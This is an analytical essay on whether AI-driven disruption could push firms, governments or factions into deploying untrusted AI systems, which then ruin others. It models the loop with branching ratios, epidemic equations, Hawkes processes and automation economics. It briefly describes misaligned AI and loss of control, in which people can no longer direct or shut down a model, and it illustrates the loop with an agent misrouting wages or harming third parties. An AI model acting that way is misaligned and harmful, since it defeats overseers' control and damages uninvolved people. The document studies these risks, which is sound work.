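# Can AI-driven disruption create the desperate actors who deepen it?

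## The loop and the terms needed to discuss it

Competition from AI can bankrupt a firm, and a rival's use of AI could help defeat an army or unseat a government. An organisation that expects such an outcome has little left to lose. It may give money, access or authority to an AI system that nobody has shown to be safe, because the system seems to offer a way out. If the system then pushes other organisations towards similar outcomes, some of them may make the same choice, and AI-driven disruption leads to more disruption.

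This proposed feedback loop has four links:

1. Disruption to ruin: AI costs an actor its customers, its military edge or its hold on power, until the actor faces what it regards as its own end.
2. Ruin to gamble: since the safe course now ends in ruin anyway, the actor takes a bet that it would refuse in better times.
3. Gamble to untrusted AI: the bet consists of giving real power to an AI system whose safety nobody has established.
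4. Untrusted AI to further disruption: the system harms others, and some of them come to face ruin in their turn.

### One firm, four links

Calder Payroll is an invented company that pays the wages of 60,000 people on behalf of 300 small employers. It owes its bank £10 million, due in nine months. Then AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, become good enough for small employers to run payroll themselves, and a third of Calder's clients leave. The owners could sell what remains for £6 million, but all of it would go to the bank, so they face ruin whether they sell or wait.

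A supplier now offers Calder an agent that could replace most of its staff and let it undercut every competitor. Suppose the plan has one chance in five of raising the firm's value to £15 million by the time the loan falls due, and four chances in five of leaving it worth £1 million. The firm's expected value under the plan is £3.8 million, well below the £6 million from a sale, so a sensible owner without debts would turn it down. But Calder's owners would get nothing from a sale, while the plan gives them one chance in five of keeping £5 million after they repay the bank, an expected gain of £1 million. The plan would reduce the bank's expected repayment from £6 million to £2.8 million.

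The bet comes to depend on untrusted AI when Calder gives the agent the passwords to its clients' payroll accounts and the right to set prices and sign contracts. Nobody has tested the agent with that much power, and the loan leaves no time to do so. Before this step, the bet could have been any risky venture, such as a currency trade or a reckless expansion abroad.

The consequences affect people who had no say in the decision. The agent might fail and send a month's wages to the wrong accounts, and some of the employers who rely on Calder might go under. Or it might work as the owners hoped and take clients from three other payroll firms, leaving one of them unable to pay its debts. That firm's owners then face the same choice Calder's owners did, and if they buy an agent too, the loop has completed once.

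A government losing a war could follow the same path, with defeat in place of bankruptcy and an AI system that selects targets in place of the payroll agent. So could a political faction that expects its opponents to destroy it once they take power.

### Ruin and the gamble

Ruin means an outcome that an actor regards as its own end, such as bankruptcy, military defeat, loss of office or destruction as a group. An organization can survive an outcome that ruins its owners or leader. Calder's business might carry on under a buyer while its owners lose everything they put in, and a country can survive a peace treaty that leads to its leader's removal. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) formally models the second case. Citizens know less than their leader about whether a war was a good idea, so they judge the leader by its outcome. A leader who is losing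 may then keep fighting a war that well-informed citizens would stop, because peace would mean removal from office.

A desperate actor is a firm, government or faction that expects ruin unless something unlikely happens. An actor can be under pressure without being desperate. For example, a software company with shrinking margins but five years of cash has other options.

Gambling for resurrection means taking a bet that is bad on average because it offers the only chance of escaping ruin. The phrase comes from finance, where it has described excessive risk-taking by troubled banks for decades, according to *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019). The paper's title suggests doubt about whether troubled banks actually do this.

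The gambler need not enjoy risk. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) describes a wartime leader who cares only about staying in office and needs the support of more than half of a group of backers to do so. When the war is going very badly, a slightly worse result barely reduces the leader's already small chance of staying in office, while a much better result could save it, so the leader seeks risk. When the war is going well, the same leader avoids risk because a bad surprise would do more harm than a good one would help. In the basic model, the gamble does not change the war's average outcome. Calder's owners also accept a worse average, and Goemans and Fey say their results would easily extend to that case.

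### Untrusted AI, enlistment and spillover

An untrusted AI is a system whose aims or behaviour nobody has shown to be safe for the power it receives. Engineers call such a demonstration a safety case, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. Because a safety case applies to a particular context, Calder's agent might have earned trust for drafting payslips but not for moving money. The report also warns that finding no risks in testing does not show that the risks are low. Testers often miss bugs, particularly when they have little access or few resources.

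Calling an AI system "untrusted" is a weaker claim than calling it "hostile". An untrusted system has not been shown to be safe, but it may turn out to be harmless. It is more plausible that a desperate firm would use an untrusted system than one it knows to be hostile. However, the claim that using untrusted systems leads to further disruption needs more support than it would for hostile ones, because some untrusted systems will do no damage.

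A misaligned AI system pursues aims its designers or users did not intend, for instance because its training rewarded something that only resembled the real goal. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), lists misalignment as a possible source of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A safety case would have to rule out misalignment, among other things. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system can be dangerous without being conscious or hostile, and that poor specifications or harmful human use can be enough.

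Enlisting an AI system means giving it real resources, access or authority in order to survive or to beat a rival. The owners enlisted the agent when they gave it the passwords. A Calder clerk who uses a chatbot to polish emails has not enlisted it.

Spillover is harm from an enlistment that falls on parties other than the one who chose it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the economic pressure to scale up makes it "privately rational" to deploy unverified AI, which means rational for the deployer when spillover isn't counted. Calder's owners, for example, gain on average from a plan that costs their bank an average of £3.2 million. Most spillover does not continue the loop. A large bank can absorb its loss, but the rival payroll firm cannot, and its failure can produce another enlistment.

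### Many desperate actors, or a loop that produces them

There is a loop if desperate actors' use of AI creates more desperate actors. This claim is easy to confuse with two others that don't describe a loop, which are that AI progress creates many desperate actors and that desperate actors use AI recklessly.

Suppose AI progress bankrupts 1,000 firms a year in one country, and each firm tries a reckless AI scheme before it closes. If the schemes harm only the owners who tried them, they cause no further failures, so there is no loop. The failures would end if AI progress stopped, once the firms already in trouble had closed. In a second country, AI progress bankrupts only 50 firms a year, but each firm's scheme brings down another firm, which then tries a scheme of its own. The second country's problem is much smaller at the start, but it has a loop, because firms would keep failing after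 AI progress stopped.

A rising count of bankruptcies linked to AI therefore cannot by itself show that there is a loop, because faster progress would produce the same rise. An investigator would have to find out whether each firm failed because of the general spread of AI or because of another desperate actor's enlistment.

Where a loop exists, the loop gain is the average number of further enlistments that one enlistment causes. The loop is self-limiting if the gain is below one and self-reinforcing if it is above one. Suppose 100 actors enlist untrusted AI and every ten enlistments lead to five more. The next rounds number 50, 25 and about 12, and the total settles near 200, so even this self-limiting loop doubles the original damage. If every ten enlistments instead lead to twelve more, the rounds number 100, 120 and 144, and the tenth round after the first exceeds 600. A brake is anything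 that lowers the gain, such as a bank with the right to take over Calder before its owners can place their bet.

Self-reinforcing growth need not last. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the Flash Crash of 2010 as an example of feedback that amplifies a disturbance. Trading algorithms contributed to a fall that wiped roughly $1 trillion off the value of US shares, but the market recovered quickly. An economy-wide loop could also stop, for example once the firms fragile enough to fail had failed.

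Economists and journalists often say "negative feedback loop" when they mean a harmful spiral. *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), in which the macroeconomic research firm CitriniResearch imagines an AI-driven crash, calls its spiral "a negative feedback loop with no natural brake". Fortune (2026) used the term in the same sense on 24 February and again two days later. To engineers, negative feedback counteracts a disturbance, as a thermostat does when it switches off the heating in a warm room. They call a spiral that adds to the disturbance positive feedback, however much harm it does. An engineer would call both of the loops in the arithmetic above positive, since each enlistment adds further enlistments. The terms "self-limiting" and "self-reinforcing" distinguish the two loops by their strength.

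### Where the idea comes from

The idea of the loop comes partly from writing about how competition could lead to an AI catastrophe. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives an illustrative example in which military leaders estimate that more autonomous weapons carry a 10 per cent chance of losing control over superhuman AI, while holding back carries a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. If they see the war as a struggle for existence, they may rationally accept the 10 per cent risk, even though the disaster would affect everyone. In this example, expecting ruin already gives leaders a reason to choose dangerous AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) similarly conjectures that automated nuclear launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent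 for such automation.

Most of this writing concerns races in general, which can happen without desperate actors. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines competitive dynamics as developers or states rushing to gain an advantage and so becoming more likely to release unsafe systems. That definition covers actors who are comfortably ahead as well as those who are failing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) does describe a feedback loop in which economic power gained through AI shapes politics and culture, which in turn favour more AI. But in its account, organisations hand over control because AI does the work better and those that refuse lose out. This process does not require anyone to make a losing bet or any AI system to misbehave suddenly.

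The idea that actors facing ruin will gamble comes from research on banks and wars, which developed without reference to AI. This research covers factions as well as states. Prorok (2013) argues that in civil wars, the leaders whom others hold responsible for the fighting have the most to fear from a poor result, so they have reason to prolong a losing war in the hope of turning it around.

The economic debate of early 2026 came closest to describing the full loop. CitriniResearch described a scenario, which it said was not a prediction, in which the companies most threatened by AI adopt it most aggressively, and their layoffs weaken the next set of companies. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, disputed how fast AI could spread through the economy. Whoever is right about the speed, the AI in the scenario does what its buyers want. The damage comes from lost wages and cancelled contracts,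 so the scenario includes threatened firms and a spiral but doesn't require untrusted AI.

No published study appears to test all four links together. Researchers have studied them separately, and evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path, as Sienicki and Sienicki caution about catastrophe arguments in general. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a laboratory game in which pairs of players chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. Players who had fallen behind tended to choose the unsafe kind more often, as did players whose opponent had just chosen it. Both patterns came from exploratory analysis, after the data had failed to support the preregistered hypotheses. The second pattern hints at how reckless choices might spread from one actor to another. But the evidence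 is narrow, because players who were behind did not face ruin and the risk of a setback fell only on the player who had taken it.

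## A simple model of when the loop grows and when it dies out

The loop gain, the average number of further enlistments that one enlistment causes, is the product of three quantities:

m = D × g × u

D is the average number of further actors that one enlistment ruins. A share g of those actors gamble for resurrection, and a share u of those gambles rely on untrusted AI. In the Calder example, the payroll agent left one rival unable to pay its debts, so D for that enlistment was 1. The chain would have stopped with the rival's owners if they had sold up, or had gambled on a currency trade instead of an AI agent.

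Nobody appears to have measured D, g or u for AI, so the loop figures in the examples below are invented and illustrate only the arithmetic.

### Adding up the rounds

Suppose E actors enlist untrusted AI in the first round. They cause mE further enlistments, which cause m²E more, and so on. The total T is

T = E + mE + m²E + m³E + …

Everything after the first term is m times the whole sum, so T = E + mT, which gives

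T = E / (1 − m)

This works only when m is below one. Otherwise the rounds never shrink and the sum has no finite value.

Suppose a sudden fall in the price of automated office work ruins 1,000 actors. If g is 0.3 and u is 0.2, 300 of them gamble and 60 of those gambles use untrusted AI, so E is 60. If each enlistment ruins five more actors, m is 5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.3. Successive rounds produce 60, 18, about 5 and about 2 enlistments, and the total over all rounds is about 86. The loop has added about 26 enlistments to the original 60, and about 430 ruined actors to the original 1,000.

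Suppose instead that the shock arrives in the middle of a wider crisis. Lenders stop refinancing, so the share of ruined actors who gamble, g, doubles to 0.6. There is so little time for testing that the share of gambles using untrusted AI, u, doubles to 0.4. m is then 1.2. The first round is four times as large, at 240, and the next three are 288, 346 and 415.

### How modest changes cross the threshold

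Because the three quantities multiply, increases in them compound. Doubling g alone would raise m from 0.3 to 0.6, and the loop would still die out. But raising D, g and u by half each would multiply m by about 3.4, bringing it to 1.01, just enough for the loop to grow. Someone tracking only one of the three would see a moderate rise and no obvious reason for alarm.

A single event could plausibly raise all three factors at once. A credit squeeze leaves rivals with thinner reserves, so each enlistment ruins more of them. It also closes off the safer ways out, so more of those who are ruined gamble, and it gives them less time to check what they are buying. But because the factors multiply, a modest reduction in one can be enough to make the loop die out. If m is 1.2, cutting u from 0.4 to 0.33 brings m just below one, even if D and g don't change.

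The total also becomes very sensitive to small changes in m as m approaches one. With g and u at their original values, the first round stays at 60, but the total is 86 when D is 5, 150 when D is 10 and 600 when D is 15. An analyst who knew only that D was within 10 per cent of 15 could put the total anywhere from about 320 to 6,000.

The formula for m is true by definition in any one round, since it only measures what that round's enlistments led to. Using the same m for the next round is an assumption. Suppose a large firm's enlistment ruins five small ones, but a small firm's enlistment ruins only half a firm on average. With g and u at their crisis values, the gain is 1.2 in the first round and 0.12 in the second, and the loop dies out. The gain could also rise from one round to the next, if every round of failures leaves the survivors weaker.

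### Running out of actors

No loop can grow forever, because the number of actors is finite and each can fail only once. As more actors fail, more of the damage from each new enlistment hits actors that are already ruined, so D falls. Epidemics that leave people immune end for a similar reason, and epidemiologists have an equation for how far they spread before they end.

The equation carries over to the loop as follows. Let r be the share of the pool that has come to ruin by the end. In the crisis example, 24 per cent of ruined actors enlist (0.6 × 0.4), and each enlistment deals a ruinous blow to five actors. The average actor in the pool therefore receives 5 × 0.24 × r = 1.2r blows. If the blows land at random, the chance of escaping all of them is exp(−1.2r). That chance must equal the share that does escape, 1 − r, so

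r = 1 − exp(−m r)

*Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases* (2025) explains the same equation as a consistency condition: the number of people who would escape an outbreak of a given size, plus the number infected, must equal the whole population. When m is 1.2, r is about 31 per cent. In a pool of 100,000 actors, about 31,000 would be ruined, and about 7,500 of those would enlist untrusted AI.

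This version treats the initial shock as negligible. *Stochastic epidemic models* (2009) gives a version for epidemics that start with a share ε of the population infected: 1 − r = (1 − ε) exp(−m r). If the initial shock ruins 1,000 of the 100,000 actors, the final share rises from 31 to about 35 per cent.

Depletion of the pool stops the loop's growth, but only late. According to *The SIR model of an epidemic* (2021), infections peak when the original gain multiplied by the share of people still susceptible equals one. With an original gain (m) of 1.2, that happens when a sixth of the pool has been ruined. Actors already enlisting at that point still do damage, and the shrinking rounds that follow ruin almost as many actors as the growing rounds did.

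| Loop gain at the start | Share ruined when growth stops | Share ruined by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 18% |
| 1.2 | 17% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 80% |

Real actors differ in how fragile they are, which may reduce the damage. *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (2026) proves that, for a given average susceptibility, an epidemic is largest when everyone is equally susceptible. If half the actors in the pool are nine times as vulnerable as the other half, and the average is unchanged, the final share drops from 31 to about 19 per cent because the fragile actors fail early and those who remain are sturdier. But according to the paper, the comparison depends on which average is held fixed. If the average pressure people can withstand is held fixed instead, the uniform population may have the smaller epidemic.

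Depletion also depends on no new actors entering the pool. New firms open and new governments take office, so over several years a loop could ruin these new actors too.

### Why a self-limiting loop can still be dangerous

Even if the rounds shrink, the enlistments can still be dangerous. Suppose each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe among N enlistments is then 1 − 0.999^N, which is about 5.8 per cent for the 60 enlistments in the first round and 8.2 per cent for the full 86. With the 7,500 enlistments in the crisis example, at least one catastrophe is almost certain.

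Most of the danger in the self-limiting case comes from the first round. Removing the feedback would lower the risk from 8.2 to 5.8 per cent, while halving the first round with the feedback unchanged would lower it to about 4.2 per cent. When the loop is weak, it can therefore matter more to keep actors from becoming desperate in the first place than to stop them from ruining one another.

The total risk also depends on whether the individual risks are independent. If the actors enlisted copies of the same system, and the only danger was a 0.1 per cent chance that every copy had the same fatal flaw, the total risk would be 0.1 per cent whether one actor enlisted a copy or all 86 did.

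### Telling feedback from a common cause

In the model so far, a single shock starts the loop, but AI progress would more likely keep bringing new actors to ruin. Suppose it produces 60 enlistments every year, on top of those that other enlistments cause. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) describes how such a system behaves. When the gain, m, is below one, activity settles at the outside rate of 60 divided by 1 − m, which here gives about 86 enlistments a year. When the gain is exactly one, activity grows linearly, and above one it grows exponentially.

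An observer who counts 86 enlistments a year cannot infer the gain, m, from that number alone. The total would be about the same with 60 fresh enlistments and an m of 0.3, 17 and an m of 0.8, or 86 and no feedback. The remedy depends on which case holds. With no feedback, only reducing the outside supply would help. With an m of 0.8, most enlistments come from other enlistments, so a brake on the feedback could prevent many of them.

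The timing of events holds more information than the count, because an enlistment that another one caused must come after it, usually within some typical delay. Statisticians use this in a model called the Hawkes process, after Alan Hawkes, who introduced it in the early 1970s. In it, the rate of events at time t is

λ(t) = μ + m × Σ h(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the background rate of events with outside causes. The sum runs over all past events, at times tᵢ, and h describes how each event's influence is spread over the time after it. The gain m, known in this literature as the branching ratio, is the average number of events that one event triggers directly. If the background is constant and m is below one, m also equals the share of all events that other events triggered. In the first example, 26 of the 86 enlistments, or 30 per cent, came from the loop.

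The best-known use of the model outside earthquake research is in finance. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, used it to estimate how many price changes in a heavily traded future on the S&P 500 share index were reactions to earlier price changes and how many were responses to news. Their estimate of the gain rose from about 0.3 in 1998–2000 to between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007, as high-frequency trading spread. They also compared two sharp falls in 2010. The estimate barely changed on 27 April, when a rating agency downgraded Greek debt, but it jumped from about 0.72 to 0.95 during the Flash Crash on 6 May. If these estimates are right, the method can distinguish an outside shock from a spiral within the market.

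Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013) soon reached a different estimate in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*. They allowed the influence of each price change to fade more slowly and concluded that markets had been close to a gain of one all along. In reply, Filimonov and Sornette (2013) showed in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* that a changing background rate can easily be mistaken for feedback. They simulated random events, using a separate rate for each trading day taken from the real market. No event triggered any other, so the true gain was zero. When they fitted the model to two-month stretches of this data, they got a gain near one for almost the whole period from 1998 to 2012.

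Much smaller shifts also distort the result. When Filimonov and Sornette joined two artificial series that both had a true gain of 0.5 but background rates 40 per cent apart, the estimated gain was 0.9. With a difference of 60 per cent, it reached one. A busy stretch next to a quiet one looks like clustering, and a model with a constant background rate can account for clusters only through feedback.

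AI progress arrives in jumps, so it would probably create this problem. If a new model puts translation agencies across a country out of business in the same quarter, their failures will form a cluster even though no agency harmed another. An analyst using a Hawkes model with a constant background would attribute much of that cluster to feedback.

Later work has improved the method without removing the difficulty. In *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019) attribute much of the apparent feedback to mishandled trends, shocks and shifts, and reject the claim that markets sit at the threshold. But *Event definition and the branching ratio* (2026) reports that clusters lasting minutes count as background if the analyst lets the background vary over short intervals, and as feedback if the intervals are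 long. The usual statistical criteria for choosing between models did not settle which was right. *Learning the exogenous rate but not the distance to criticality* (2026) finds that when a system is very close to the threshold, analysts can learn the outside rate from the data but not how far the gain is from one, the quantity that matters most for judging the danger of the loop.

Company failures are closer to the loop than share prices are. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) estimates a branching ratio for them and warns that the economic cycle may distort it, because a recession bankrupts many firms at once. Even a perfect estimate would include every way one bankruptcy leads to another, such as unpaid invoices, not only those that involve AI.

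Sornette's partial solution is to compare outside surges and changes in the gain as explanations of the same data. In simulations where only an outside surge caused the burst, this procedure wrongly detected a self-reinforcing episode in 0.5 per cent of cases. It can still give wrong results if it assumes the wrong delay between cause and effect, and nobody knows how long it takes for one firm's use of an AI agent to push a rival into a gamble. In a related test, assuming a delay twice as long as the true one raised the false alarm rate from 4 to 34 per cent. Estimating the delay from the same data kept the rate at 4 per cent, but the test then caught only 65 per cent of the genuine self-reinforcing episodes, compared with 79 per cent when the delay was known. Without outside knowledge of the delay, a short record can show whether the gain exceeded one, but not reliably how large it was.

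The procedure also needs many events. By Sornette's formula, detecting a gain of 1.2 with 50% probability requires roughly 150 events during the episode, and detecting a gain of 1.05 requires about 2,000. A loop only slightly above the threshold could therefore do a great deal of harm before the procedure detected it.

Tracing individual cases avoids some of these problems. In the 2015 outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in South Korea, which Sornette reanalyses, contact tracers documented who infected whom for 98 of 134 later cases. A fit with a constant gain gave 1.77, as if the disease were still spreading freely. When the gain could vary, the estimate fell from about 3.9 for people who fell ill between 17 and 27 May to nearly zero for those who fell ill later. New cases still rose until 1 June because infections take time to show. Enlistments could likewise keep rising for a while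 after a brake begins to work.

### When averages mislead

An average can also hide wide variation. In the MERS outbreak, five people accounted for 83 per cent of the documented transmissions, while most patients infected nobody. Enlistments might be just as uneven, because an AI agent that runs a cloud provider can harm far more firms than one that runs a payroll company.

A dangerous loop can look harmless for longer when a few enlistments cause most of the others. Suppose the gain is 1.2 and the number of further enlistments each one causes follows a Poisson distribution. A chain that starts from a single enlistment then has about a 69 per cent chance of dying out by itself. If instead one enlistment in twenty causes 24 more and the rest cause none, the average is still 1.2, but the chain dies out about 98 per cent of the time. Several enlistments that cause no others would therefore be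 weak evidence that the loop is self-limiting.

The formula also ignores cumulative damage. Suppose a payroll firm has enough cash to survive one price war but not two. The first rival to use an AI agent drains the firm's reserves without ruining it, so D appears to be zero. When a second rival does the same, the firm fails, even if the second agent is no more powerful than the first.

Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, studied systems of this kind, in which each member of a network changes state once a certain fraction of its neighbours have changed. Watts had in mind fads, riots and power failures, but the model could equally describe firms that fail once a certain fraction of their competitors, customers and lenders have failed. If the threshold is 18 per cent, a firm with five neighbours or fewer fails as soon as one of them does, while a firm with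 six or more can survive the loss of one. Watts calls a member "vulnerable" if a change in one neighbour is enough to change it.

A small shock can set off a very large cascade only if the vulnerable members are sufficiently connected to one another. Let pₖ be the share of members with k neighbours, ρₖ the chance that such a member is vulnerable, and z the average number of neighbours. The condition is

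Σ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ / z > 1

The left-hand side is a kind of loop gain for the vulnerable members alone. It is the average number of new links along which one member's failure can spread, allowing for the chance that the member is too sturdy to fail.

Near the threshold, a sparse network produces cascades of many sizes, so small and medium-sized ones give some warning of large ones. In a dense network near the threshold, almost every shock dies out because most members have too many neighbours for one failure to topple them. Watts simulated 1,000 shocks to a network of 1,000 members with about six neighbours each. Only one set off a large cascade, which spread through the entire network. Once enough vulnerable members had fallen, the sturdier ones had several failed neighbours and fell too. Beforehand, that shock looked no different from the others, and someone who had seen only the other 999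 would have judged the system very stable.

Differences among members can make a network more or less vulnerable to cascades. Watts found that a wider spread of thresholds makes large cascades possible in more networks, because it creates some members that are both fragile and well connected. This is the opposite of the epidemic result, in which unequal vulnerability reduced the damage. A wider spread in the number of neighbours makes the network less vulnerable to random shocks, but a shock to one of the best-connected members is then far more likely to start a cascade than a shock to an average one. Which actor became desperate first would therefore matter a great deal to the loop.

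## How AI pushes firms toward failure

Calder Payroll lost its clients because AI agents let them do the work themselves. Other firms may lose business to a rival that uses AI to undercut them, or keep their clients only by cutting prices. AI can also hurt firms in trades that don't use it, because people who have lost their jobs elsewhere spend less. Economists have begun to model this last route in detail because it might let the damage spread by itself, as each firm that cuts its wage bill reduces other firms' sales.

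These models cover only the first link in the loop, from AI disruption to desperate firms. A spiral of layoffs and falling sales would make firms desperate, but the loop also requires that their desperation lead them to deepen the disruption.

### Why firms replace more workers than is good for them

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, ask why firms would keep replacing workers when they can all see that workers are also customers. Their model has N identical firms in one sector, where people initially do all the tasks at a wage w per task. Each firm can hand any share α of its tasks to AI at a cost c per task, saving s = w − c on each. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and fitting AI to each further task costs more than the last. A friction parameter, k, sets how steeply that cost rises.

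Workers spend a share λ of their income on the sector's products. If they lose their jobs, new work or benefits replace a share η of their lost wages. Each automated task therefore reduces the sector's sales by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The firms split the sector's sales equally, so the firm that automated the task bears only ℓ/N of this loss and its rivals bear the rest.

Consider a firm that has automated a share α of its tasks and is thinking of automating slightly more. It would save s per task, pay kα to fit the AI in, and lose ℓ/N in sales. It stops when the saving no longer exceeds the two costs, which happens at

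α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms could make a binding agreement to maximise their joint profit, they would count the whole loss of sales and choose

α = (s − ℓ) / k

The gap between the two is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, as long as both shares lie between zero and one. The gap is zero when N is 1, because a monopolist bears the whole loss. The gap widens as the number of firms grows, so competition makes the excess worse.

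Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example in which AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and 30 per cent of lost wages are replaced. If the wage and the friction are both set to 1, the saving per automated task, s, is 0.70, and the sector's lost revenue per automated task, ℓ, is 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35. With very many firms, ℓ/N is close to zero and each firm automates 70 per cent of its tasks. If the firms could agree on a rate, they would automate 35 per cent, so competition doubles the rate. With seven firms, the competitive rate is still 65 per cent.

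Excess automation makes firms poorer than they would be under an agreement, but not necessarily poorer than they were before AI. At a common automation rate α, each firm's profit per task changes by sα − ℓα − kα²/2 compared with no automation. In the example, the agreed rate of 35 per cent raises profit by about 6 per cent of the original wage bill. At the competitive rate of 70 per cent, firms replace most of their staff but make exactly the same profit as they did with no automation.

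Whether firms end up worse off than before depends on the share of lost income that workers recover. The table varies that share, assumes a very large number of firms, and keeps the example's other numbers.

| Share of lost wages replaced | Tasks automated under competition | Tasks automated by agreement | Change in profit under competition, as a share of the original wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
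| 100% | 70% | 70% | +24.5% |
| 60% | 70% | 50% | +10.5% |
| 30% | 70% | 35% | 0 |
| 0% | 70% | 20% | −10.5% |

With many firms, profit falls below its starting level only when each automated task destroys sales worth more than half of what it saves (ℓ > s/2). Even then, a firm with healthy margins survives. Because the firms are identical, the baseline model cannot show some failing while others carry on, which is what happened to Calder.

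One extension of the model lets the number of firms vary, which brings it closer to describing failure. In its simplest version there is no friction, workers spend all their income in the sector, and each automated task destroys more in sales than it saves in costs. Suppose outside customers spend £100 million a year in the sector, a firm needs £5 million of profit to make entering worthwhile, and full automation leaves each firm £5 million worse off. The sector then has room for 20 firms without automation but only ten with it. But this compares two possible markets and does not follow firms from one to the other. A firm that has already paid to enter would carry on for as long as it covered its running costs.

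### When one firm's automation leads others to automate

In the baseline model, a firm's best level of automation is (s − ℓ/N)/k, which does not depend on how much its rivals automate or how much outside customers spend. If rivals automated twice as much, or half the outside customers disappeared, the firm would earn less but automate just as much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas emphasise that this makes voluntary restraint hopeless, since a firm gains by automating even if it knows that everyone else will hold back. The baseline also contains no spiral, because firms overshoot by a fixed amount and weak sales do not lead them to automate more.

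Most of their extensions would dampen a spiral if there were one. If wages fall as people lose their jobs, workers become cheaper relative to AI, and firms have less reason to replace them. If owners spend part of their profits in the sector, firms recover some of the lost sales. If AI produces more than the workers it replaces, each firm has an extra reason to automate, because it can take a larger share of the market. Rivals do the same, so the gains cancel out and excess automation grows. But a larger share is worth less when total spending falls, which weakens this motive too. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect that layoffs in several sectors at once would reinforce one another, though they do not model this.

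In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) find a spiral in a model where every firm uses AI, either alongside a full team of people or in place of part of the team. A full team earns more from each additional customer, because people can check and tailor the work. But a firm has to pay its team even when customers don't come, while it pays for AI only when it uses it. A firm therefore does better with a full team only if its market is large enough. Because wages fund part of local spending, firms that cut their teams shrink the market for other firms, which gives those firms more reason to cut theirs.

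The authors' central numbers show how this works. They start from US professional services, where receipts in 2022 were about 2.61 times payroll. They assume that a full team earns an extra 15 cents per dollar of market size, and that each dollar cut from payroll takes 61 cents out of the market. Suppose AI can replace 37.5 per cent of a team:

- If all the other firms keep their teams, the market is 2.61 times a full payroll. Keeping the team earns a firm an extra 0.15 × 2.61 = 0.39 payrolls, more than the 0.375 it would save by cutting. It keeps the team.
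- If all the others cut, the market shrinks to 2.61 − 0.61 × 0.375 = 2.38 payrolls. Keeping the team now earns an extra 0.36, less than the saving, so the firm cuts too.

Two outcomes can sustain themselves: all firms keep their teams, or all cut them. Once about 48 per cent of firms have cut their teams, the rest have reason to follow. Banerjee and Wang call this defensive automation, because firms do it to survive in a small market rather than to earn the most in a growing one. When wages are fixed, as in this example, every firm ends up with less profit than if all had kept their teams.

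Expectations can also start the cascade. Suppose each firm reconsiders its staffing every two years on average, discounts the future at 5 per cent a year and can switch at no cost. By the paper's formulas, a shared belief that everyone will automate can then fulfil itself even if 99 per cent of firms still have full teams. A shared belief that firms will return to full teams can also fulfil itself when only 8 per cent have them. Switching costs narrow the range in which beliefs decide the outcome. With the same review interval and discount rate, that range disappears once cutting a team and rebuilding it would together cost about a third of a year's payroll.

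However, this spiral occurs only under narrow conditions. In the central case, AI must be able to replace between 35.9 and 39.2 per cent of a team. Below that range firms keep their teams, and above it they cut them, whatever other firms do. The range is less than one percentage point wide in the low-feedback scenario and about eight points wide in the high-feedback scenario. Falling wages narrow it by making a full team cheaper, and quick re-employment nearby narrows it by keeping money in the local market. The 15-cent advantage of a full team was chosen to illustrate the model, not estimated from data, so nobody knows whether any real industry lies in the range.

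### The CitriniResearch scenario and Citadel's reply

CitriniResearch told a much larger version of this story in February 2026, as a memo looking back from June 2028. In the memo, US unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent by then and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 per cent from its peak. CitriniResearch made up the memo's news headlines.

In the scenario, software companies lose revenue even from clients that stay. One large client tells its supplier that it could use AI to build a replacement, and gets a 30 per cent discount for staying. Other clients cut jobs, which hurts suppliers that charge for each user. Clients that cut 15 per cent of their staff also cancel 15 per cent of their licences from ServiceNow, a real company that sells software for managing office work. ServiceNow responds by cutting its own staff and spending the savings on AI. CitriniResearch suggests that doing nothing would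 only have made the company fail more slowly.

CitriniResearch claims in its scenario that the companies most threatened by AI became its most aggressive adopters. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's baseline, a threatened firm automates exactly as much as a secure one. In the scenario, the threat itself makes the firm automate more, so excess automation, which is fixed in the baseline, reinforces itself. CitriniResearch offers no data for the claim, and it acknowledges that earlier incumbents such as Kodak and Blockbuster resisted new technology and declined slowly. It explains the difference by arguing that companies whose shares have fallen by 40 to 60 per cent, with boards demanding answers, no longer have the option of resisting.

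Laid-off workers then push down pay in the jobs they move into, as when a product manager who earned $180,000 starts driving for Uber for $45,000. The top tenth of US earners account for more than half of consumer spending, according to the essay, so losing a fairly small number of well-paid jobs causes a large fall in sales. The people who lose those jobs live on savings at first, which delays the fall by two or three quarters and makes the problem hard to see in the data.

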